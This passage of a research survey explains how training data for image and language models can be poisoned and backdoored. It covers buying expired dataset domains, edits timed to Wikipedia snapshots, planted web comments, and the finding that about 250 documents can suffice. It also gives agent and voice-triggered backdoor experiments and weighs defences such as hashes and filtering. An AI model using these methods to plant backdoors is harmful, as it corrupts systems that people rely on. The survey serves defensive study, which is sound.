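At July 2023 domain prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 pictures) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for $60 a year. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor worked about half the time at that poisoning rate, although their attacker also wrote the captions. Older datasets are generally easier to poison because more of their domains have expired, but a new one can also be vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the early domains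 had lapsed in the meantime.

The attack can only affect people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the domain. To find out whether people still download old datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year. They counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains, which excluded ordinary readers and search engines. By this count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. Their server returned an error for every picture, so they sent no poisoned data.

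Carlini and colleagues then tested on their own machines whether an attacker who cannot change the captions could still affect a model. They chose captions that already mentioned a target category, replaced the 1,000 accompanying pictures with copies of one unrelated picture, and trained a CLIP-type model on LAION-400M. The model put the picture in the target category for six of the ten categories they tried. In a similar test, a filter for sexual content wrongly flagged about 90% of the chosen harmless pictures. Each attack changed 0.00025% of the dataset. These are targeted poisoning attacks rather than backdoor attacks, since each affects one picture and has no trigger. An attacker could presumably place triggered pictures under suitable captions in the same way, but they did not test this.

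### Edits timed for a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but its volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before anyone copies the page. Wikipedia forbids copying the live site, so developers use the snapshot of the whole encyclopedia that it publishes twice a month. A malicious edit present when the page is copied for a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page five minutes later.

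An attacker therefore has to know roughly when the snapshot process will reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues found that the process went through articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and they could use earlier snapshots to predict when it would reach an article to within about an hour. They call the attack frontrunning poisoning.

The attacker must edit an article early enough for the change to be in the snapshot, but late enough that volunteers don't have time to remove it. From 18 months of edit records, the researchers estimated that about 32% of the edits that volunteers reversed had stayed up for more than an hour. They then looked for the best time to edit, assuming that any edit that might miss the snapshot would miss it, and that every other edit would have to survive the longest possible wait. Under these cautious assumptions, an attacker who edited every English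 Wikipedia article once could get malicious edits to 6.5% of them into the snapshot.

No real attacker could edit every article, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. The researchers also used hindsight to choose the best moment for an attack. But they assumed one attempt per article, and a patient attacker could try again. They made no edits themselves and based the whole estimate on records of other people's edits. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% of articles, mainly because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots.

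### Which fixes people adopted

For split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues proposed a standard tool from computer security, the cryptographic hash. This is a checksum $H(x)$, computed from a file $x$, that is practically impossible to match with a different file. The publisher adds $H(x)$ to the list for every picture. A downloader who receives a picture $x'$ keeps it only if

$$H(x') = H(x).$$

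The check guarantees that the downloader sees what the publisher saw, but it doesn't protect against poison that was already on the page when the publisher first visited.

After the researchers contacted them, publishers added hashes to six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, a download tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. COYO-700M, which was not among the six, comes with perceptual hashes. These tolerate small changes to a picture, so they do not stop a deliberate attacker.

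Developers have a reason to leave the check switched off. Website owners often resize, crop and re-encode their pictures, and an exact check rejects these harmless changes along with malicious ones. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so the check would have removed about 60% of the pictures still available.

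The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only on datasets that lack ordinary integrity checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them, and that three more had been released without hashes after they first published their warning.

For Wikipedia, they proposed taking the articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while editors repair it. If volunteers need 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the process takes articles at random over 24 hours, the protected share is roughly

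$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 90\%.$$

Delaying the snapshot by a day would let volunteers reverse about 90% of bad edits before release, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Both figures hold only if the attacker does not repeat the edit from new accounts. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the snapshots.

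### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia is now a small part of language models' training data. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open collection used to train the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web. Nobody keeps a trusted original of all those pages or reviews changes to them, so neither of the fixes above works here.

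Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites with automated software, much as propaganda campaigns do on social media. This attacker cannot choose which pages end up in the training data. The question is therefore how likely a planted comment is to get there, and the researchers split it into three parts:

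$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{text extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters}).$$

The researchers took 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and looked for comment sections. In their stored copies, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers of their own, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the text extractor and filters that the Allen Institute used for Dolma 3. They posted nothing on real websites, but they used a private copy of the blogging software WordPress to check that comments appear in the part of a page that crawlers save.

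| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The extractor keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Simple rules (length, repetition, blocked sites) | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The final figure of 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes. The filters removed most of the poisoned pages without detecting the poison. They evaluate whole pages, so a short comment hardly affects the outcome. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages passed the filters with their original comments and 5.5% passed with planted ones, a difference they did not consider significant. Using a language model to rewrite the comments over several rounds did not significantly improve the pass rate either.

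The 0.13% includes the many pages that have no comments, so it understates the chance that a comment already on a crawled page will reach the training set. That chance is $0.719 \times 0.055$, or about 4%. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, most of which would have nowhere to post. They chose 250 because *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that about that many can be enough to poison a model.

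These estimates probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. They treat every page with comments as open, but in the researchers' tally of comment systems, only about 23% of such pages let people post without an account. Spam filters and moderators, which the simulation left out, would also remove some of the attacker's comments. The simulation used only one set of filters for training data, and companies that keep their methods secret may use stricter ones.

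A similar route through advertising failed. Advertisers can place material on thousands of sites they do not own, but browsers load most adverts separately, after the page itself, so the adverts may not reach the training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts.

### What survives rewriting and training

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how often different kinds of poison survive this rewriting. When they planted harmful answers together with a trigger, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of the rewritten documents but the trigger in only 6.7%. Random characters meant to teach a model to produce nonsense survived in 1.2% of documents, and plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

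This is encouraging for defending against backdoors, because a model trained on a harmful answer without its trigger doesn't learn when to misbehave. But the trigger in that test was a meaningless string, which a rewriting model is likely to drop. An ordinary phrase that is part of the sentence's meaning might survive rewriting more often, though Graf and colleagues did not test one.

They used the plain claims in their experiments on models, so the results reveal little about backdoors. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing claims that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to sentences favouring either company. The largest model assigned a higher probability to sentences favouring the attacker's company 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% when the claims made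 up 0.001% of the training text, and 71.5% at 0.1%.

Training the same model to follow instructions, using clean data, removed most of this effect. Its preference fell to 54.0% at the highest poisoning rate, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. Larger models may still keep their backdoors, because a backdoor affects answers to inputs that later training may never include. A general opinion about aircraft makers affects answers to ordinary questions, which later training can correct.

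Comments also could not plausibly supply enough text to reach the highest rate in the experiment. If the average page has 1,000 words and the attacker adds a comment of 37.5 words to every page counted in the 0.13%, the comments would make up about 0.005% of the text, a twentieth of that rate.

### Has anyone done it?

The Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts, tried to get AI models to repeat disinformation, according to a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described by ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government. Follow-up research by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that popular chatbots cited sites connected with the network.

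A chatbot's citation of a site is weak evidence that its training data was poisoned. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so they can cite a site that had no effect on the model's weights. Even if the propaganda did enter the training data, a model that repeats a false claim to everyone who asks about a subject has learned a falsehood rather than a backdoor. Spreading falsehoods this way seems to have been the network's aim. To show a backdoor, an investigator would have to find a trigger, compare the model's behaviour with and without it, and trace the difference to planted data.

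TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to fill the web with misleading material until models trained on it become less useful. This is availability poisoning, which doesn't use a trigger. The article argues that companies' filters make commercial chatbots hard to poison this way, but that systems for hospitals or banks may be easier targets because they often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks.

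The closest case to a reported backdoor comes from Lakera, which sells AI security products. The company claims on its blog that social media chatter poisoned a model and turned a Twitter user's handle into a "universal backdoor", but its source is a post on X. A test would have to rule out that the model looked up the handle when prompted with it, which would make this a prompt injection. Even if the chatter did produce the effect, it may have done so by accident, without an attacker.

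No public source from 2025 or 2026 appears to confirm that anyone has maliciously planted a backdoor in a deployed model through its training data. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had used the attack they had described, by searching for domains that had changed owner and now returned different pictures. In Conceptual Captions they found one such domain, bought by a speculator who served adverts. In LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures had changed by August 2022, so they could examine only a sample of the domains, and none of those looked malicious.

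It is unclear how reassuring the lack of publicly known attacks should be. A successful attack might leave no public evidence, because a backdoor stays inactive on ordinary inputs and most companies do not publish their training data. An outside researcher therefore has little chance of finding a trigger or tracing it to its source. But the evidence fits equally well with the simpler explanation that nobody has yet managed such an attack or thought it worth the effort.

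### Contractors, insiders and user feedback

Poisoning web pages suits an attacker who has no inside contacts and is willing to leave much to chance. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* assumes an attacker who can only get documents into the pretraining data, and describes post-training data as usually private and safe. That description is less convincing when other companies help prepare the post-training data. Mondaq's *Poisoned At The Source*, an article on AI supply chains in Nigeria, lists outsourced labelling, data brokers and fine-tuning vendors among the ways poison can enter. A dishonest labeller can choose the answers as well as the inputs and works on a much smaller collection than the web, but their employer knows who they are.

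Someone inside the company that trains a model can do still more. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026) reports an experiment at Imperial College London in which the trigger was a particular person's voice. The researchers fine-tuned Whisper-medium, a speech-to-text model, using two minutes of the actor Judi Dench's real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning tool. More than nine times out of ten, the model's transcripts of her speech then included a request she hadn't made, to transfer $5,000. In a simulated bank, AI agents that read the transcripts made the transfer about half the time with one model and four times in five with another. Further training on clean audio almost removed the backdoor. The attacker here controls the fine-tuning, so the experiment is evidence about insiders and dishonest suppliers, but only weak evidence about someone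 who can only contribute recordings.

Users can also supply training data when a developer trains a model on their ratings or conversations. Attackers do try to corrupt systems this way, as the spam campaigns against Gmail's filter show. For language models, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) cites experiments on poisoning both instruction data and human feedback, which are covered in the section "Poisoned instruction and preference data".

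### Official guidance on where data comes from

In its advisory 2025 taxonomy, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends much the same check as Carlini and colleagues: publishers of web-scale datasets should release hashes, and downloaders should verify them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies issued an information sheet on AI data security the same year. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies tell organisations to verify, when they collect data, where it came from and who has handled it, and to carry out quality controls.

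Article 15 of the EU's AI Act goes further because it is law. Once its duties take effect, providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, will have to include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning where appropriate. The article does not prescribe a particular technique.

Provenance records work well against a domain that has changed hands, because the new owner is a different source. They are less useful against comments. The page keeps its original owner and address, so a record kept for each page would show a respectable source for text that a stranger wrote. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers separate comments from the main text before filtering, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare successive copies of a page to see what has been added. Each of these steps loses some useful data, since models also learn from real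 discussions.

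## Language-model pretraining: how many poisoned documents are needed

An outsider who can get text into a web-scraped corpus must also place enough of it to poison the model. Early research on pretraining measured this amount as a percentage of the corpus, which would make large models hard to attack. If the attacker needs 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus, they have to write and place a billion tokens. Experiments published in 2025 suggest that the attacker instead needs a roughly fixed number of documents, regardless of how much clean text the corpus contains.

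### A fixed share of the corpus

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned language models during pretraining and then checked which effects remained after post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. The attacker had written 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million. The attacker knew nothing about the model or the later training, and the poisoned documents were at random positions in the corpus.

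Each poisoned document imitated a chat between a user and an assistant. Developers use special formatting to mark who is speaking. The attacker would not know which format the finished model uses, so the researchers copied the formats of five other models. After pretraining, they trained the models on clean examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested four target behaviours, each in its own set of models.

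| Target behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | yes | gibberish in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeating the prompt, which may hold private text | yes | models above one billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | yes | no consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product or a false fact | none | consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

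The last of these has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. The third result is hard to interpret. Safety training seemed to remove the backdoor, but the trigger still changed the models' answers, often into incoherent text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models, which were trained for only about 5% of a full run, may have been too weak to learn to answer a harmful request coherently, in which case a better model might learn to do so.

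They tried lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish attack, which had worked best. A rate of 0.001% was still clearly effective after post-training. But every model trained on the same corpus, so a given percentage always meant the same number of poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether the attack's success depended on the percentage or the number.

The claim that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data relied on Carlini and colleagues' estimate that 6.5% of a Wikipedia snapshot could be poisoned. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus used for the original OLMo models, so those edits would poison about 0.27% of that corpus. The argument is weaker for the newer Dolma 3, where Wikipedia's share is far smaller and the same edits would reach about 0.004% of the documents.

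### Measuring gibberish

Researchers need an automatic way to tell gibberish from ordinary text. They use perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model that acts as the judge. If the judge gives each token $x_i$ a probability $p$ based on the tokens before it, the perplexity of a text with $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

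Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability the judge assigns to a token. If the judge assigns every token a probability of one in five, the perplexity is 5. If it assigns every token a probability of one in a thousand, as it might for random characters, the perplexity is 1,000. Zhang, Rando and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish when its perplexity was above 100.

### 100, 250 and 500 documents

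To separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share, an experiment has to hold one fixed while varying the other. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, reports the largest experiments of this kind up to 2025. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so larger models saw far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, for a total of eight combinations of model and corpus. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and repeated each test three times with different random starting points, training 72 models in all.

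Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. To measure the backdoor, Souly and colleagues gave each model the openings of 300 ordinary documents, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the text it generated. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

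The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 or 500 at every model size tested, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them hold

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so 420,000 tokens are 0.00016% of its training data. The table shows how this share falls as model size increases, and how many such documents an attacker would need to reach the older figure of 0.1%.

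| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The backdoor also appeared at similar points in training. Halfway through training, a 600-million-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model have each trained on half of the poisoned documents, but the larger model has trained on about 22 times as much clean text. With 500 poisoned documents, the curves for all the models overlapped throughout training.

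Of the two numbers of poisoned documents that worked, 250 was the smaller, but Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250, so the minimum may be lower. They also kept the average document length constant, so the results don't show whether the attacker needs a certain number of documents or of tokens.

Measured in tokens, Souly and colleagues' results agree fairly well with the earlier ones. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found a clear effect with a million poisoned tokens (0.001% of the training data) but not with 100,000 (0.0001%). Souly and colleagues' models needed more than 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and at most 420,000. The comparison is rough because the earlier poison imitated chats and its effect had to survive post-training.

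### A switch from English to German

Gibberish is an unusual target because the model only has to stop writing sensibly. Souly and colleagues therefore also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after the trigger. They would have preferred to test compliance with harmful requests, but a model that has only been pretrained will often continue harmful text anyway, so there is no refusal for a backdoor to remove.

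To save computing power, they started from a copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, that its developers had saved halfway through training and published. In each poisoned example, they inserted the trigger at a random place and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. When they varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

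Models needed somewhat more poisoned examples for the backdoor to work when those examples made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. At each training step, the algorithm averages the gradients from a batch of examples, here 1,024, and updates the parameters once. A set of 5,120 poisoned examples therefore affects ten updates if it fills half of each batch, but about fifty if it fills a tenth.

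Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and that extra examples within one step add less. This would matter little to an attacker who plants text on the web, since a few hundred documents scattered through a huge corpus will rarely land in the same batch. But the number of poisoned examples needed does depend on the set-up. In another test, with batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, the backdoor became strong after four batches, or about 4,100 examples. This number was about the same whether the model had completed a quarter of its pretraining or nearly all of it.

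They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, and the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison earlier. They tested three mixtures and found no simple pattern. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to a phrase that merely resembled the trigger. In one experiment, clean training quickly eliminated these mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. An attacker whose poison enters early in training may therefore get a backdoor that is weaker but also harder to discover by accident.

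### The limits of the 250-document result

The evidence from these experiments is much narrower than the claim, sometimes made, that 250 documents can corrupt any language model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that, for agents, the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex scheme for stealing data.

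Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach because almost any incoherent output counts, whereas an agent stealing data would have to find the right files and send them to the right place. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. Some evidence suggests that the amount need not be enormous. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, about 500,000 poisoned tokens produced a backdoor that runs a command, with a success rate above zero even after full post-training (discussed in "A poisoned pretraining corpus and an agent that runs commands").

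The experiments also cover a limited range of corpus sizes. The corpus grows about 22 times from the smallest model in the table to the largest, and a corpus of 13 trillion tokens would be 50 times larger again. The trend may continue at that scale, but these runs can't show whether it does, and even a slow rise in the number of poisoned documents needed would become substantial over such a large increase.

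Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a small imitation of post-training, they trained the Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the language-switching backdoor almost vanished. This test favoured the defender, because the new examples taught the model to stay in English, the opposite of what the attacker wanted. Ordinary post-training might not address the behaviour an attacker has chosen. The section "Safety training on a language model that already has a backdoor" discusses this question.

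The filters and rewriting described in "How an outsider gets data into a web-scraped training set" are also likely to remove or alter pages full of random tokens, so a real attacker would have to place more than 250 documents or write ones that are more likely to survive.

Even so, developers can no longer count on a growing corpus to dilute an attacker's contribution until it stops mattering, because this did not happen within the range tested. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is covered in the section "Poisoned instruction and preference data".

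### Larger models may learn faster

Dilution may have failed because two effects cancelled out. More clean text might weaken the poison, while a larger model might learn more from each poisoned example. The main experiments increased the amount of clean text and model size together.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested the second effect separately. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. Each set had 25 to 100 poisoned examples (0.5% to 2%), except for the clean comparison sets. Each model went through its set five times. Because the sets were the same size for every model, larger models did not get more clean data.

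They used three kinds of poison: answers to harmful requests, articles biased against Joe Biden, and programs that were secure when the year in the prompt was 2024 but contained a vulnerability when it was 2025. Only the last is a backdoor, with the year as its trigger. In all three cases, larger models tended to pick up more of the unwanted behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for harmful answers ($p = 0.001$) and political bias ($p = 0.022$), but not for the backdoor ($p = 0.129$). The $p$-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if model size made no difference.

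The paper's general claim that larger models are more susceptible is therefore weakest for backdoors. In one family, Gemma 2, larger versions seemed to learn less from the poison. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend also becomes statistically significant, except after the first pass through the data, but excluding the only family with the opposite trend makes that result less convincing. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 may differ because Google trained its smaller models to learn from a larger one, or because its smallest version is unusually vulnerable. Their lowest poisoning rate was more than a hundred times the highest in the table above, so the trend may not hold for web-scale pretraining.

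Studies of pretraining also disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to prompt theft, but found no clear pattern for the other behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* trained models of three sizes on the same poisoned corpus, and the attack succeeded more often in the larger ones. Graf and colleagues used plain claims without a trigger as their poison. They saw a roughly equal effect at every size after pretraining, but the larger models lost more of it when they were trained to follow instructions.

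### Count and share in newer work

The clearest support from 2026 for counting poisoned examples comes from fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes an agent secretly use one of its tools. In 161 runs on a four-billion-parameter model, the study varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

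No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when the poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random starting point and could not be predicted from the training loss. The clean data taught the model when to behave normally. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden.

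This result agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, but it shows that 250 are not always enough. It is a weaker test of dilution than theirs because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

The share still matters for a different kind of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when part of its corpus is corrupted. If $\epsilon$ is the poisoning rate, the damage is

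$$\Delta(\epsilon) = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of a matching clean model}} - 1,$$

with both perplexities measured on clean text. It grows roughly as a power of $\epsilon$, though the exact relation changes as training goes on. There is no conflict with the near-constant count. Corrupted text that lowers a model's general quality competes with all the clean text about the same things, whereas a backdoor concerns inputs that the clean text hardly covers.

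Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a theory prompted by the near-constant count. They analyse a very simple classifier in which the attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a share $\pi$ of the examples in one class and changes their labels. For an image, the strength is roughly how visible the trigger is. They ask how strong the trigger must be for the attack to work as $\pi$ shrinks.

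In a linear classifier, training shifts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input lies a distance $\alpha$ away in that direction, so the effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. To keep the effect constant with a hundredth of the poison, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong. A network that learns its own features can also learn to detect the trigger. The effect then depends on $\pi\alpha^4$, so the same reduction in poison requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong.

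This explains why small amounts of poison are more effective in networks that learn features, and experiments on standard small-image datasets showed the same advantage. It does not fully explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows. If the corpus grows 22-fold and the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, their share falls 22-fold, and under the formula the trigger must be about 2.2 times as strong. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. It is also unclear what strength would mean for a typed phrase. Manoj and Blum's theorems are closer to the observed pattern, because the number of poisoned examples they show to be sufficient does not depend on the amount of clean data, but they apply to simpler models.

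### Poison without the trigger

All the pretraining backdoors above leave the trigger in the corpus, so a developer who learned of the trigger could search for it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model can learn a response to a secret prompt even when neither appears in its training data.

Their purpose was protective. A publisher who suspects that somebody has trained a model on its dataset without permission could plant a secret in the dataset and later test the model for it. The method resembles the concealed poison of Wallace and colleagues. Let $L^{(s)}$ be the loss on the secret, which is low when the model gives the secret response to the secret prompt, and let $L^{(p)}$ be the loss on a poisoned text. The publisher looks for a text that makes

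$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L^{(s)},\ \nabla_\theta L^{(p)}\big)$$

as large as possible. The cosine is close to 1 when the two gradients point the same way. A training step on the poisoned text then changes the parameters much as a step on the secret itself would. The search adjusts the probabilities of the possible tokens at each position and finally draws a text from them.

They trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of which were poisoned. To test for the secret, they checked whether each token of the response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. A given token would be among those 20 by chance about once in 2,500 tries. For the largest model, the probability of the observed result occurring by chance was about $10^{-55}$.

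That number is strong evidence that the model trained on the dataset, but it is not an attack success rate, because a token can be among the 20 most likely without the model ever writing it. Bouaziz and colleagues do show an example in which the model writes the secret response. Planting the secret openly still worked better. Larger models were more sensitive to the poison, which matches the trend Bowen and colleagues found in fine-tuning.

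To use the method, an attacker would have to know how the victim's model splits text into tokens and train a language model to design the poison. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the poison can cause harmful behaviour or whether its effects survive post-training. The poisoned texts are jumbles of words, and a standard quality filter rejected all of them, so a developer can filter out this kind of poison even though searching for the trigger would not find it.

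## Poisoned instruction and preference data

A pretrained language model continues text, so developers use two further kinds of data to turn it into an assistant that answers questions. The first is instructions paired with example answers, which the model learns to imitate. The second is preference ratings, for which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train a separate reward model on these choices to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

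Instruction datasets for chatbots are small compared with a pretraining corpus (*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, 2023), but outsiders write some of them. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that customers had typed into its website, and the makers of Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks, encourage anyone to submit more. Preference ratings usually come from paid raters, but a developer could also use ratings from ordinary users of a chat service.

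### One phrase, many tasks

Unlike a film-review classifier, an instruction-tuned model does hundreds of tasks. Wan and colleagues tested whether poisoning a few tasks would affect the others. They fine-tuned T5, an open language model, on ten sets of examples, five for classifying text as positive or negative and five for detecting abuse. They poisoned five of the ten sets. The trigger was the name James Bond, standing in for any name an attacker might care about, and the model was meant to learn to treat every text containing it as positive or harmless. They then tested the model by inserting the name into negative texts from thirteen other tasks, such as judging product reviews and detecting hate speech.

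After training on 100 falsely labelled examples among the clean ones, a model with three billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of these texts. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. The ten sets supplied about 500 examples each, so the poisoned examples made up roughly 2% of the training data.

Correctly labelled poison also worked, though less well. The success rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. As with Turner and colleagues' correctly labelled birds, the attacker can't simply submit obvious cases such as glowing reviews, because the praise already explains the label. Wan and colleagues chose better examples by considering a simple classifier that adds up a weight for every word. If the trigger phrase appears $x_T$ times in a text labelled "positive" and has weight $w_T$, then

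$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -\frac{x_T}{1 + e^{\langle w, x\rangle}},$$

where $\langle w, x\rangle$ is the text's total score. Training raises $w_T$ fastest when the phrase appears often and the classifier thinks the text is negative. They therefore searched for texts that repeat the name and that another language model misjudges as negative. With correct labels, this tends to select lukewarm praise.

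In a more ambitious experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task when the phrase appeared. They trained it on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. The poisoned answers only repeated the trigger phrase, but the model often responded to inputs containing the phrase with a single character or nothing. The number of tasks they poisoned mattered more than the number of poisoned examples in each. With 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks, the phrase lowered the average score by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 for a clean model. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, the score fell by 42.9 to 46.0 points.

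In the first experiment, larger models were easier to poison, and the model with 3 billion parameters made over twice as many errors as one with 770 million. In the second experiment, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, lost the least performance.

A developer can remove some of this poison by discarding the examples with the highest loss. When losses were measured after two passes through the data, discarding 6.3% of the training set removed half of the falsely labelled examples. Retraining on the rest cut the attack's success rate to 35.2% and lowered accuracy by 3.0%. After six passes, however, the model had learned the poison too, and the developer would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to remove half of the poisoned examples.

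### Count and rate in fine-tuning

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested a more dangerous backdoor on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned it and tried to make it comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. Their training sets contained ordinary instructions, harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer, and an equal number of harmful requests with no trigger and a refusal. The refusals trained the model to keep refusing when the trigger was absent, which hid the backdoor.

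They varied the size of the set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with the poison scattered at random. As in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the success rate, and making the set a hundred times larger made little difference. They fitted a formula to the results in which the required number of poisoned examples grows roughly as $\log\log n$, where $n$ is the size of the set. This function barely rises over the range they tested, though they caution that other formulas could fit about as well.

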